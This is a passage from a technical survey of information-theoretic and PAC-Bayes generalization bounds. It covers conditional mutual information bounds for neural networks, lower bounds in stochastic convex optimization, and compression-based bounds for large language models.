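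In a separate experiment, they trained 216 small networks on artificial data and measured how well different quantities predicted the gap in cross-entropy. The correlation was 0.56 for the entropy of the loss and 0.64 for its entropy given the label. It was only 0.02 for the information in the weights and −0.03 for the number of weights. The theorems about these two entropies assume a network that doesn't depend on the training set, so for trained networks the correlations are only empirical evidence.

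### Showing the observer less of the supersample

A bound based on the information in the losses applies only to the loss that the experimenter measured. For example, a small amount of information in the errors doesn't limit the generalization gap in cross-entropy. Lu and colleagues point out that bounds based on the model itself can cover different loss functions, and recent work has tightened these bounds too.

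In Dong and colleagues' 2025 paper, the observer sees the model and only one record from each pair. Suppose a learner receives a single coin flip, stores it and predicts that the next flip will be the same. Its training error is zero and its population error is one half. If the observer sees both records in the pair, they differ half the time, and the stored value then reveals the selection bit, which indicates the record the learner used. The observer therefore gains 0.35 nats on average. An observer who sees only one record gains 0.22 nats, which the Jensen–Shannon formula converts to exactly one half. An observer who sees neither record learns nothing about the selection bit, so no valid bound could use that information alone.

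In May 2026, Lu and colleagues combined this idea with a more general supersample, in which the learner trains on n records chosen at random from n + m. Setting m = 1 gives the leave-one-out bounds. As m goes to infinity, CMI bounds become ordinary mutual information bounds, because identifying a record in an unlimited pool amounts to knowing its contents. The framework reproduces many earlier bounds and yields new ones, which in two examples are tighter than the single-example bound of Bu and colleagues and an earlier CMI bound that considers one pair at a time. In numerical tests, showing the observer only one record tightened some of the new bounds further.

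### Does measuring the information explain anything?

Estimating any of the loss-based information terms requires the network's losses on images it didn't train on, and those losses already give the test error. For example, in their 2025 experiments on error rates, Dong and colleagues pool all the images into one table that counts right and wrong answers separately for training images and unused ones. The table already contains the training error and the test error. Computing the information from it and then inverting the Jensen–Shannon formula returns the same test error.

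The direct method also takes much less computation. A single run with 4,000 unused images measures a 1% error rate with a standard error of about 0.16 percentage points, whereas the MNIST experiments needed 150 runs at each size. The theorems are rigorous, but the plotted bounds are estimates because the information in them is estimated. The risk certificates in the previous section are looser but come with a stated level of confidence.

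The close match between the bounds and the generalization gap is weak evidence that the theory explains generalization. The exact formula for error rates, like the zero-error identity, only restates the gap. The information must therefore be large for a network that fits random labels and small for one that generalizes, regardless of why it generalizes.

Defenders can reply, as for the zero-error identity, that limits on the information can come from a learner's structure, with nothing to measure. Harutyunyan and colleagues apply their bound to classes of finite VC dimension, to ensembles (which combine several models' predictions) and to stable algorithms, whose output changes little when one training example changes. Hellström and Durisi bound the evaluated CMI for N classes by

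d log( (N(N − 1)/2) × 2en/d ),

where d is the Natarajan dimension, a version of the VC dimension for more than two classes. With N = 10, d = 10 and n = 10,000, this is 124 nats. The square-root bound is then 16 points, and the zero-error bound is 1.8. Tighter inequalities make any such structural result more useful, which is a real benefit of the work on fast rates.

This reply works for simple classes of models, but the formula requires 2n to be larger than d + 1, and for large networks the dimension usually far exceeds the number of training images. The formula would also give the same guarantee for real labels as for random ones. Hellström and Durisi suggest that their bounds might eventually guide the design of networks, since the bounds track the effects of width, depth and learning rate. But designers could use the test error just as well, unless someone can predict the information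 before training.

A few researchers have begun to look for such predictions. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) compares the distributions of training and test examples in each layer of a network. The KL divergence between them shrinks from layer to layer, as the data-processing inequality requires. Depth may therefore play a role in generalization, though the inequality doesn't determine how much the divergence shrinks. The paper calculates that amount exactly only for linear networks that separate two Gaussian classes.

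Wang and Mao suggest combining loss-based information with measurements of the gradients during training. The weight-based SGLD bounds already use gradients, so they can connect the information to what happens at each training step, though they are looser by the end of training. Loss-based bounds don't depend on the details of training, so they are easy to apply to any algorithm, but they leave out most of what is needed to explain generalization.

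## Stochastic convex optimization, where accurate learners must carry information

Slow-rate and fast-rate bounds shrink only if their information term grows more slowly than n. In stochastic convex optimization, a family of learning problems, the generalization gap still shrinks, but for some distributions the information of every accurate learner grows in proportion to n. The information per record then stays constant, so neither bound shrinks, with or without the square root.

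Suppose the hospital records d yes-or-no markers for each patient and codes each as 1/√d or −1/√d, so every record z is a vector of length 1. A model w is a vector of length at most 1, and d may be far larger than n. The loss must be convex in w, so the loss of the average of two models is never higher than the average of their losses. The loss must also be L-Lipschitz, so moving w by a distance s changes it by at most L × s.

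The simplest such loss is −⟨w,z⟩, where the inner product ⟨w,z⟩ multiplies w and z marker by marker and adds the results. Let μ be the mean record in the population and z̄ the mean of the training records. The gap is the average of ⟨w, z̄ − μ⟩. This is at most the average distance between z̄ and μ, which is at most 1/√n for every learner and every d.

For other convex losses, Feldman showed in 2016 that a model with the lowest possible training loss can overfit badly unless n is at least of order d. Gradient descent, the version of SGD that uses every training record at each step, avoids this problem if its steps are small enough. It is then stable, meaning that replacing one training record barely changes the final model, so the loss on a record hardly depends on whether the learner trained on it. In *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*,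 Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022) cite bounds of order 1/√n, the best worst-case rate any learner can achieve, on its gap and its excess risk after n² steps of size proportional to n^(−3/2).

### Gradient descent reveals its training set

Haghifam and colleagues show that the information-theoretic bounds fail to give this rate. In one of their examples, retold here with genes, each patient carries exactly one of d = 2n² equally common variants. The patient's record z has a 1 for that variant and 0 for the others, and the loss is −⟨w,z⟩. Starting from zero, gradient descent usually ends with a weight of about 1/√n on every variant in the training set and zero on the rest.

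The loss is therefore about −1/√n on a training record and almost always 0 on an unused one. The gap is about 1/√n, or 0.01 at n = 10,000. But the losses alone identify the training record in nearly every pair, so the information is close to its maximum of n bits. Since these losses can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the square-root bound is about 2.35 for every n.

Adding Gaussian noise to the trained weights, the usual remedy, fails in a second example. Each record consists of d = 1.5n² × 2ⁿ fair coin flips, coded as 0 and 1. With n = 10 training records, d is 153,600, and about 150 positions are 0 in all ten. Haghifam and colleagues choose a loss that makes gradient descent give exactly these positions a distinctive weight. An unused record almost certainly has a 1 in at least one of them, so nearly every selection bit can be recovered from the model.

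Noise strong enough to hide the pattern has to cover all d positions, which moves the model so far that the loss changes by an amount that doesn't shrink with n. Weaker noise leaves the selection bits readable. PAC-Bayes bounds also fail on this example, including the supersample-based version by Grünwald and colleagues.

These examples concern only one algorithm, and a better one might have solved the problem. In the gene example, a learner that always outputs the zero vector has an excess risk of only about 0.7/n, and its output carries no information about the training data.

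### Why every accurate learner has the same problem

*Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (Livni, 2023) shows that changing the learner doesn't help with the mutual information I(W;S). The loss is the squared distance between w and z, and the records are the hospital's markers. For any learner that reaches an average excess risk of ε from n records on every distribution, there is some distribution for which I(W;S) is at least of order d/(ε⁵n⁶), up to logarithmic factors. The same lower bound holds for the sum of the single-example terms that Bu and colleagues use.

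For fixed n and ε, this grows in proportion to d, while the number of records needed for learning doesn't depend on d. But the theorem matters only in very high dimensions. When ε is of order 1/√n, it makes the square-root bound larger than 1/√n only if d exceeds about n^3.5.

For cutoffs, the mutual information was large because the model could encode a reading very precisely. Here a rounded model is accurate enough, and Livni shows that rounding can limit the information to about d log n. But d can be huge, and a single memorized record contains d bits, so a large I(W;S) doesn't show how many records a model has memorized. CMI counts at most one bit per record, and Livni left open whether some optimal learner could keep it below order √n. Training on only √n of the records would limit CMI to √n bits, but the excess risk would shrink only like n^(−1/4).

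Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that with the loss −⟨w,z⟩, every learner that reaches excess risk ε with high probability has a CMI of at least order 1/ε² for some distribution. The optimal number of records is also of order 1/ε², so a learner that needs only that many has a CMI proportional to n. Adding ‖w‖²/2 to the loss, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, makes the problem easier and lowers both orders to 1/ε, but the CMI is still proportional to n. Measuring the information one pair at a time doesn't help either.

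This also rules out learners that rely on only a few training examples. Steinke and Zakynthinou showed that a model that depends on only k training examples has CMI at most k log(2n), so k must be at least of order n/log n.

The proofs use fingerprinting, a technique from research on privacy. Suppose nature draws the mean record μ from a suitable prior, whose parameter κ is larger when μ tends to be shorter. For every learner, a lemma by Steinke and Ullman then gives

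average of ⟨w, z̄ − μ⟩ = (κ/n) × average of ⟨w, μ⟩.

With the loss −⟨w,z⟩, the left side is the gap. A learner lowers its population loss by making ⟨w, μ⟩ large, so an accurate learner must have a gap. In the hardest case κ is of order n, which makes μ about as long as the error in estimating it. The gap is only of order 1/√n, but the loss on an unused record varies by at most about 1/√d between records, so when d is much larger than n, an observer can easily see that the training records have lower losses.

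In *On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in ℓp Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues (2025) turn this into an attack. A tracer who knows the population receives the model and one record, and decides whether the record was in the training set. For every learner with an average excess risk of order 1/√n, there is a distribution on which some tracer flags a constant fraction of the training records. This tracer flags a new record with probability at most ξ, which can be as small as we like if d is large enough.

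The tracer fails against differentially private learners, whose output distribution barely changes when one record does. But when d is larger than n, these learners have excess risk of order √d/n at best. Voitovych and colleagues show that any learner whose excess risk is lower than this by more than a logarithmic factor is traceable on some problem. For classes of bounded VC dimension, by contrast, a tracer can identify at most about (VC dimension) × log² n training records. For cutoffs, the number doesn't grow with n.

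### From the model to the losses

These lower bounds for every accurate learner apply to the information revealed by the model. *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (Yueksel, 2026) gives a lower bound for the losses, which could have revealed much less than the model. It shows that for some distribution, every accurate learner has a loss-difference CMI (the information in the difference between a pair's two losses, as in the image experiments) of order n bits.

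The theorem covers smooth convex losses of ⟨w,z⟩ with a nonzero slope at zero, such as the logistic loss, with or without a regularizer like ‖w‖²/2. It requires the learner's models to have length at most 1 and the sample size n to be of the optimal order for the accuracy the learner reaches. For every such learner, the gap is at most 4L/√n. The main results have a machine-checked Lean proof.

| Work | Learners | What must be large for some distribution | Dimension d |
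|---|---|---|---|
| Haghifam and colleagues | Gradient descent | Information in the losses, of order n | 2n² |
| Haghifam and colleagues | Gradient descent, with or without added noise | CMI, of order n, unless the noise changes the loss by a constant | 1.5n² × 2ⁿ |
| Livni | All that are accurate on average | I(W;S), of order d/(ε⁵n⁶) | Any, but it matters only above about n^3.5 |
| Attias and colleagues | All that are accurate with high probability | CMI, of order n | Order n⁴ log n as published, n² log n in the preprint |
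| Voitovych and colleagues | All with average excess risk of order 1/√n | Number of traceable records, of order n | Order n log(1/ξ) |
| Yueksel | All with models of length at most 1 that are accurate on average | Loss-difference CMI, of order n | Order n |

The results for every learner require accuracy on a whole family of distributions. Accuracy on one distribution would not be enough, because a learner that always outputs the best model for that distribution is perfectly accurate on it, and its output carries no information about the training data.

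### The training mean

Yueksel's main example uses the loss ‖w‖²/2 − ⟨w,z⟩, which is half the squared distance from w to z, minus a constant. The learner minimizes the training loss, so it outputs the training mean z̄, as in the Gaussian example. If every marker is a fair coin flip, then μ is zero, the gap is exactly 1/n, and the excess risk is 1/(2n).

Consider a pair in which the learner trained on record a and not on record b. The loss on b minus the loss on a is ⟨z̄, a − b⟩. Because a contributes 1/n of the mean, this splits into

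(1/n) × (1 − ⟨a,b⟩) + (1/n) × the sum of ⟨c, a − b⟩ over the other training records c.

The inner product of two unrelated records is about 1/√d in size, so the first term is almost exactly 1/n. This term contains the selection bit because it lowers the loss of whichever record the learner used. The second term is noise with mean zero and a standard deviation of about √(2/(nd)).

The signal is therefore √(d/(2n)) times the standard deviation of the noise. At d = 64n this ratio is 5.7, and the record with the lower loss is almost certainly the training record. At d = n the ratio is 0.7, and each pair carries about 0.29 bits. When d is much smaller than n, the n pairs together carry only about d/4 nats.

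For other learners, Yueksel proves that the average signal in the loss differences is of the same order as their typical size. A general inequality for a fair coin then gives a lower bound of (average signal)²/(2 × mean squared difference) nats per pair. The constants in the theorem are very small and give about 0.0004 bits per pair for this loss. Yueksel measured about 0.9 bits per pair for the training mean and for a regularized logistic regression, at d = 64n and with μ drawn from a prior.

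### The bounds use the wrong scale

Mutual information doesn't depend on the size of the loss differences. If they were all a thousand times smaller, the signal and noise would shrink together, and an observer could identify the training records just as well. The bounds account for size by multiplying the information term by the range of the loss. Here ⟨w,z⟩ can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so the range is 2, but a typical loss difference at n = 10,000 and d = 640,000 is 0.0001.

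Replacing the range with the typical size gives a bound that Yueksel derives from the same inequality:

|gap| ≤ average over pairs of √(2 × mean squared loss difference × information).

The root-mean-square (RMS) loss difference is also a bound on the gap, without any information term. These are the figures for the training mean with fair-coin markers and n = 10,000:

| d | Information per pair | Range-scaled bound | RMS loss difference alone | RMS-scaled information bound | True gap |
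|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0025 nats | 0.14 | 0.0014 | 0.00010 | 0.00010 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 nats | 1.26 | 0.00017 | 0.00011 | 0.00010 |
| 640,000 | 0.69 nats | 2.35 | 0.00010 | 0.00012 | 0.00010 |

At d = 100, the information tightens the bound substantially, since the RMS loss difference alone is 14 times too large. At d = 640,000, leaving the information out gives a slightly better bound. In Yueksel's measurements for the training mean, with n from 50 to 3,000, the range-scaled bounds were at least 128 to 6,290 times the gap, while the RMS loss difference was 12–13% above it.

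Fast-rate bounds don't correct the scale. At d = 640,000, the information divided by n is 0.69 nats for every n, so a bound of that order doesn't shrink as n grows. This learning problem satisfies the Bernstein condition with β = 1 and B at most 4, and its true excess risk shrinks like 1/n. The bound of Grünwald and colleagues still doesn't shrink, because it contains CMI/n.

The random rounding that Dong and colleagues use for image classifiers does fix this. With the losses rescaled to between 0 and 1, a difference of 0.0001 only slightly changes the chance of rounding to 1. The information in a rounded loss falls to about 10⁻⁹ nats, and their formula converts it into the exact gap. Yueksel instead adds Gaussian noise to the loss differences. Noise as large as the range restores the right order, but the RMS loss difference gives the same order without an information term.

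### Comparing neighboring models

In *Sample-Conditioned Hypothesis Stability Sharpens Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, Wang and Mao replace the usual supersample, which has one model and two records, with one record and two models whose training sets differ only in that record. They measure how well an observer can tell from the two models' losses on the record which model trained on it.

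If the learner is stable, the two losses are close. Let β be the largest change in any loss that replacing one training record can cause. The range in the bound then becomes β:

|gap| ≤ β × average over records of √(2 × information).

The information is at most log 2 per record, so the bound is at most 1.18β. In the gene example, β is of order 1/√n, so the bound shrinks at the right rate even though the new information term is as large as the old one. The bound also works for gradient descent in the coin-flip example. For the training mean, replacing one record moves the model by at most 2/n and changes the loss by at most 4/n, so the bound is at most 4.7/n.

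Stability alone limits the gap to β, so the information doesn't help in these cases. It does help with the two predictors that always contradict each other, where one record can change which one is chosen. In that case β is the full range of the loss for every n, but the information is at most one bit, so the combined bound shrinks at the correct rate of 1/√n.

Wang and Mao also define four weaker kinds of stability that replace some of the worst cases in β with averages, and prove versions of the bound without a square root. But the fix depends on the learner being stable, which accuracy alone doesn't guarantee.

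### Compressing the model

Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, keep the usual supersample but measure the information in a compressed copy of the model. They randomly project the model onto far fewer dimensions, add noise or round the result, and map it back. The bound is the sum of a square-root term with the CMI of the compressed copy and the amount by which compression changes the generalization gap.

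For the loss −⟨w,z⟩, a random projection onto a single dimension is enough. The generalization gap depends only on an inner product, which the projection approximately preserves, and one noisy number carries little information however large d is. The resulting bound is 8/√n for every learner, dimension and distribution on records of length at most 1. Bounds of the same order hold for the strongly convex example of Attias and colleagues and the squared distance used by Livni, because the extra terms in those losses cancel in the gap.

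The result shows that the CMI framework can produce a bound that shrinks on these examples. The bound doesn't explain why a particular learner generalizes, since it is the same for every learner. The direct argument at the start of this section gives 1/√n in two lines. The projection bound also gives only a slow rate: for the training mean at n = 10,000, it is 0.08, while the true gap is 0.0001.

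Sefidgaran and colleagues argue that good generalization doesn't require memorization. For the loss −⟨w,z⟩, they show that every learner has a compressed counterpart with nearly the same generalization gap, from which no tracer can reliably identify a constant fraction of the training records. This doesn't contradict the lower bounds, because the compressed model can have norm greater than 1, and the theorem of Attias and colleagues doesn't apply to such models. The result also compares gaps rather than population losses, and even a learner that ignores its data has a gap of zero.

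### What carries over to neural networks

Livni considers convex optimization a good model of large neural networks, because both can have far more parameters than examples, and in both, whether a learner overfits depends on the algorithm. If the comparison holds, a vacuous information bound is weak evidence that a network overfits. For example, in high dimensions the mean of the training examples reveals nearly every selection bit, but its generalization gap is 1/n.

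Yueksel's theorem requires d to be at least 32n, which is not extreme, since the LeNet-5 network that Hellström and Durisi trained had about 14 weights per training image. The almost linear growth of information in their experiments resembles the pattern in the theorems, but it may come from the prior they used.

The distributions in the lower bounds are a better reason for caution. In the fair-coin example, the best model is the zero vector and everything the learner outputs is noise. More generally, the proofs need a μ that is barely distinguishable from zero, whereas photographs of clothing have much more structure. The theorems also concern the worst distribution in a family, and Yueksel leaves open what accuracy across the family implies for any single distribution.

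How closely the bounds follow the gap also depends on the choice of loss. An image's error is 0 or 1, so two errors are either equal or differ by 1. When a network makes few errors, most pairs have a difference of zero and carry little information, which is why the loss-based bounds could follow the gap closely. Cross-entropy is more like the convex losses, because it can change by small amounts. If training lowered it by a tiny but consistent amount on every training image, one could recover all the selection bits from the losses while the gap stayed negligible.

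For bounds based on weights, Haghifam and colleagues think their result casts doubt on adding Gaussian noise to study SGD in deep learning. But their example needs a dimension that grows exponentially with n, and some bounds for noisy networks have been non-vacuous in practice. The stability-based repair may not transfer easily to deep learning either. Wang and Mao point out that learners with zero training loss tend to be unstable, and many large networks reach zero training loss.

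## Language models, where the bound comes from compressed size

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. For the image classifier certificates, researchers added noise to the weights to keep the information finite, but for language models, which can have billions of weights, they usually base the bound on the size of the file that stores the model.

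### A prior over files

To get a PAC-Bayes prior, we can agree on a file format before seeing the training data and give every model with a file of L bits a probability of 2^(−L). These probabilities must add up to at most 1, which Kraft's inequality guarantees if no valid file is the beginning of another. We can make ordinary files meet this requirement by putting each file's length at its start, which adds about 40 bits to a file of a billion bits.

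Training produces one model, so the posterior puts all its probability on that model, and the KL divergence to the prior is log(2^L) = L ln 2. The divergence is finite without any noise because the prior gives individual models positive probability.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) starts from the ideal case, the Solomonoff prior, where L is the length of the shortest program that produces the model. Nobody can compute that length in general, but the size of any file that encodes the model is an upper limit on it, so the bound still holds when that size replaces L.

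The proof is short. By Hoeffding's inequality, the training loss of one fixed model falls more than t below its population loss with probability at most e^(−2nt²), for losses between 0 and 1. We choose t for each model so that this probability equals δ × 2^(−L). Over all models the probabilities add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ every model satisfies

population loss ≤ training loss + √( (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

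A model with no training errors gets a fast rate. If its true error rate is ε, it gets n independent examples right with probability at most e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ × 2^(−L) gives the version in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026):

population loss ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

A model with 250 million weights stored at 4 bits each takes up 125 megabytes, or one billion bits, which is 693 million nats. With 5 billion training tokens, that is 0.139 nats per token. Suppose the loss is 1 when the model's top guess for the next token is wrong, and that the tokens are independent for now. The square-root bound then adds 26 percentage points to the training error. If the model made no training errors, the fast-rate bound would be 14%. The confidence term ln(1/δ) is too small to make a visible difference.

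No model predicts every next token of ordinary text, so the zero-error bound is useful only for tasks where a fixed rule determines the right answer. A learner that outputs the shortest program consistent with its data will always output one no longer than the rule itself. With a 1,000-bit rule and 10,000 examples, the learner's error rate is at most 7%. This bound follows from the simplicity of the task and requires no measurement of the trained model, but finding the shortest program is usually infeasible.

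### Tokens that depend on each other

Tokens in a text are not independent. After "New", "York" is much more likely than usual. An early paper by Lotfi and others avoided this problem by treating each document as one example. Because there are far fewer documents than tokens, this required extreme compression. They trained versions of GPT-2 in a small random subspace of the possible weights, so each model could be stored as a random seed and a short list of coordinates. The bounds were non-vacuous, but the models generated ungrammatical text.

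*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts tokens instead. For a fixed model, let Zᵢ be the expected loss on token i, given the text before it, minus the actual loss. Zᵢ has mean zero whatever the earlier text was, so the Zᵢ form a martingale difference sequence.

This property can replace independence in Hoeffding's argument, which needs a limit on the average of e^(λ(Z₁ + … + Zₙ)). Hold the first n − 1 tokens fixed. The factor e^(λZₙ) then averages at most e^(λ²Δ²/8), where Δ is the range of the loss. We can take that factor out, do the same for token n − 1, and continue back to the first token. The limit is the same as for n independent tokens. This is Azuma's inequality, and it gives

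average expected loss ≤ training loss + Δ√( (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ),

where n is the number of tokens. However, the left side averages only over contexts that occur in the training text, with the next token drawn afresh. The theorem does not cover new contexts.

The loss must also have a finite range, but it is infinite when a model gives the true next token a probability of zero. Lotfi and colleagues therefore mix each prediction with a small share α of the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and α = 0.1, the range is 18.8 bits.

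They computed bounds for GPT-2 models on 9 billion tokens of web text, and for Meta's LLaMA2 models on 1.2 trillion tokens from a public dataset called Amber. They compressed the models only by rounding the weights after training, which is called quantization. The LLaMA2 models in this table have 2 bits per weight:

| Model | Bound on loss, bits per token | Bound on top-guess error |
|---|---|---|
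| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 7.61 | 74.8% |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 8.50 | 79.2% |
| GPT-2, 774 million | 10.47 | 89.5% |
| Random guessing, GPT-2 vocabulary | 15.62 | 99.99% |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | 4.28 | 47.6% |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | 4.52 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | 6.14 | 56.2% |
| Random guessing, LLaMA2 vocabulary | 14.97 | 99.99% |

(The paper's summary table gives 6.39 for the largest model, next to error rates that belong to its chat version.)

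Every bound is non-vacuous, but within each family the largest model has the worst bound, even though larger models predict text better. At 2 bits per weight, the size of the compressed file adds about 6 percentage points to the bound on top-guess error for the 7-billion-parameter model and about 20 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Storing the largest model at 4 bits per weight preserves more of its accuracy but loosens its bound to 7.33 bits.

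Lotfi and colleagues tested whether a bound of 7.6 bits was weak enough for a very crude model to match. They used Markov chains, which predict the next token from counts of what followed the last few tokens. The best Markov bound was 10.5 bits, using one token of context. With four tokens it rose to 22.4 bits because the table of counts became so large, while a GPT-2 model restricted to four tokens had a bound of 7.9 bits.

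### When the loss varies little

Azuma's inequality uses the largest possible variation in the loss. In 2025, Finzi and others replaced it with one that uses the variation measured on the training text, as empirical Bernstein bounds do for independent data. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem.

For each token, take the average loss implied by the model's own probabilities, subtract the actual loss, and divide by Δ. Call the result A, and pick a number s between 0 and 1. The proof divides each factor 1 + sA by its average given the preceding text. Each ratio then averages 1, and so does the product of all of them, which by Markov's inequality is rarely large. Taking logarithms gives

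average expected loss ≤ training loss + ΔC/s + (Δ/s) × average of (sA − log(1 + sA)),

where C is the information per token, including a few nats in total for the confidence level and the choice of s. For small deviations the last term is about sσ²/(2Δ), where σ is the root-mean-square difference between the implied and actual losses.

A larger s reduces the information term and increases the variation term. If σ is above Δ√(2C), the best s gives a total of σ√(2C), a slow rate with σ in place of the full range. If σ is smaller, s can go almost to 1, and the total is between ΔC and 2ΔC, a fast rate.

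After smoothing the predictions, Finzi and others get

average expected loss ≤ training loss + C ln(vocabulary size) + Σ√C + √(2C),

where Σ measures the variation. For the 125-megabyte model, with GPT-2's vocabulary, the linear term is 1.50 nats, √(2C) is 0.53 and the variation term is 0.37Σ. The linear term is larger than the other two combined if Σ is below 2.6. Azuma's inequality with α = 0.1 adds 3.4 nats.

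So the fast-rate term can dominate at a realistic scale, but only because C is large. The example has 20 tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. With that ratio and 4 bits per weight, C stays at 0.139 nats regardless of model size, so √C doesn't shrink either. Finzi and others still expect larger models to have smaller gaps, because the variation and the accuracy lost to quantization both decrease with size.

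### Shorter files

C itself shrinks only if the file grows more slowly than the number of weights. Qiu and colleagues achieve this by storing a recipe for training the model instead of its weights.

The method uses a teacher and a student that start out identical. The teacher trains on real text. At each step, the student generates candidate batches of text from a fixed random seed, and a selection rule picks one so that the chosen batch is distributed like the teacher's output. The student trains on that batch, and the file records only the batch's position in the list, which takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits. If the two models agree exactly, the first candidate will do, so the position takes few bits to record however unpredictable the text is. Anyone with the file can regenerate the batches and repeat the student's training.

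For a 247-million-weight model that predicts text one character at a time, from a vocabulary of 96 characters, the bound is 0.26 nats above the training loss at 20 characters per weight. For a file that stores each weight in 4 bits, the same formula gives a gap of at least 1.16 nats. With the number of characters fixed at 2 billion, the bound on the loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million weights. Qiu and colleagues also tested models with up to a billion weights on ordinary tokens. At 20 tokens per weight, their bounds tightened as the models grew and were tighter than those for an idealized 4-bit file that loses no accuracy.

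The square-root terms dominate again at this level of compression. The formula implies that Σ√C and √(2C) together account for at least 0.18 of the 0.26 nats, so further compression will reduce the gap roughly in proportion to √C. The number of bits per weight falls as a power of model size. If that trend continues, the certified gap goes to zero, but this is an extrapolation from a curve fitted to five model sizes.

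The file also grows when a model trains on the same text repeatedly. In a run on 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling, but after about one pass the information term rose faster than the loss fell, so the bound got worse. The calculation may exaggerate this, since the file never gets shorter when the model forgets something.

In practice nobody can write these files, because the number of candidates to search grows exponentially with the KL divergence for a whole batch. Qiu and colleagues calculate the length instead, since PAC-Bayes requires only that a short file exists. For a model with 100 million weights, they estimate a 99% probability that the true length is within 1% of the calculated one.

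### What the guarantee covers

These bounds limit a model's next-token loss on text like the training text, and they apply only to the model that the compressed file reproduces. For example, Qiu and colleagues' guarantee covers the student model but not the teacher.

The bound applies to the compressed model, which could differ from the original in important ways. Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 on number sequences, some generated by short programs and some random. As they rounded the weights more coarsely, recall degraded far sooner for the random sequences than for the program-generated ones. The bound may therefore leave out much of what the original model memorized, and overfitting is most likely in that memorized content.

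Lotfi and colleagues answer that their quantized models write good text and that people use such models in practice. Qiu and colleagues add that developers increasingly train models by distillation, as they did with their student model. Both replies are reasonable for models deployed in compressed or distilled form, but the guarantee still doesn't cover the original model.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) tries to bound the original model's loss by taking the bound for a simplified version and adding the measured difference between the two models' losses. The allowance for error in that measurement contains no information term, so the text used for it must be new to both models. With such text, one could measure the original model's loss directly.

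The other main objection is that next-token loss is a poor measure of performance on tasks. For example, fine-tuning LLaMA2 for dialogue was meant to make it more useful in conversation, but it loosened the 7-billion-parameter model's bound from 4.28 to 4.54 bits.

In reply, Lotfi and colleagues estimated the expected loss at training contexts for GPT-2 models of four sizes, using LLaMA2-7B to draw the next tokens. The estimates had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on standard language tests and 99.1% with perplexity, another measure of next-token loss. This is weak evidence, because almost anything that improves steadily with size would correlate strongly across four models. The correlations are also for the quantity they bound rather than the bound itself, which gets worse as GPT-2 gets larger.

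Their better reply to the worry about old contexts is that many contexts have several plausible continuations, especially at the start of a sentence, so a model that had only memorized the training text would do badly when the next token was redrawn. Some applications also start from known contexts, as when biologists design antibodies by proposing changes to existing sequences. The best antibody model had a bound of 1.62 bits per token, compared with 4.86 for random guessing.

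Some newer papers bound performance on tasks directly. *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* considers reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, which developers use for mathematics and programming. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* covers models that grade other models' answers. In the second paper, the file contains only a small set of added weights, because the base model was fixed before the grading data came in. The file still has to be very small, since there are far fewer graded examples than tokens. With 10,000 examples, even a 1,000-bit file would add 19 percentage points to the square-root form of the bound.

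*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents that do machine-learning research. An agent that tries many models against the same validation set may overfit it. The agent therefore has to describe its best model in a short message, and a second procedure rebuilds the model from only that message and the training data. For a message of at most B tokens, the information term is (B + 1) × ln(vocabulary size), or about 227 nats for 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000. With 10,000 validation examples, the square-root form adds 11 percentage points. The paper describes this bound as loose because it gives every string of tokens equal weight, and suggests using a language model as the prior, which would give sensible messages a smaller information term.
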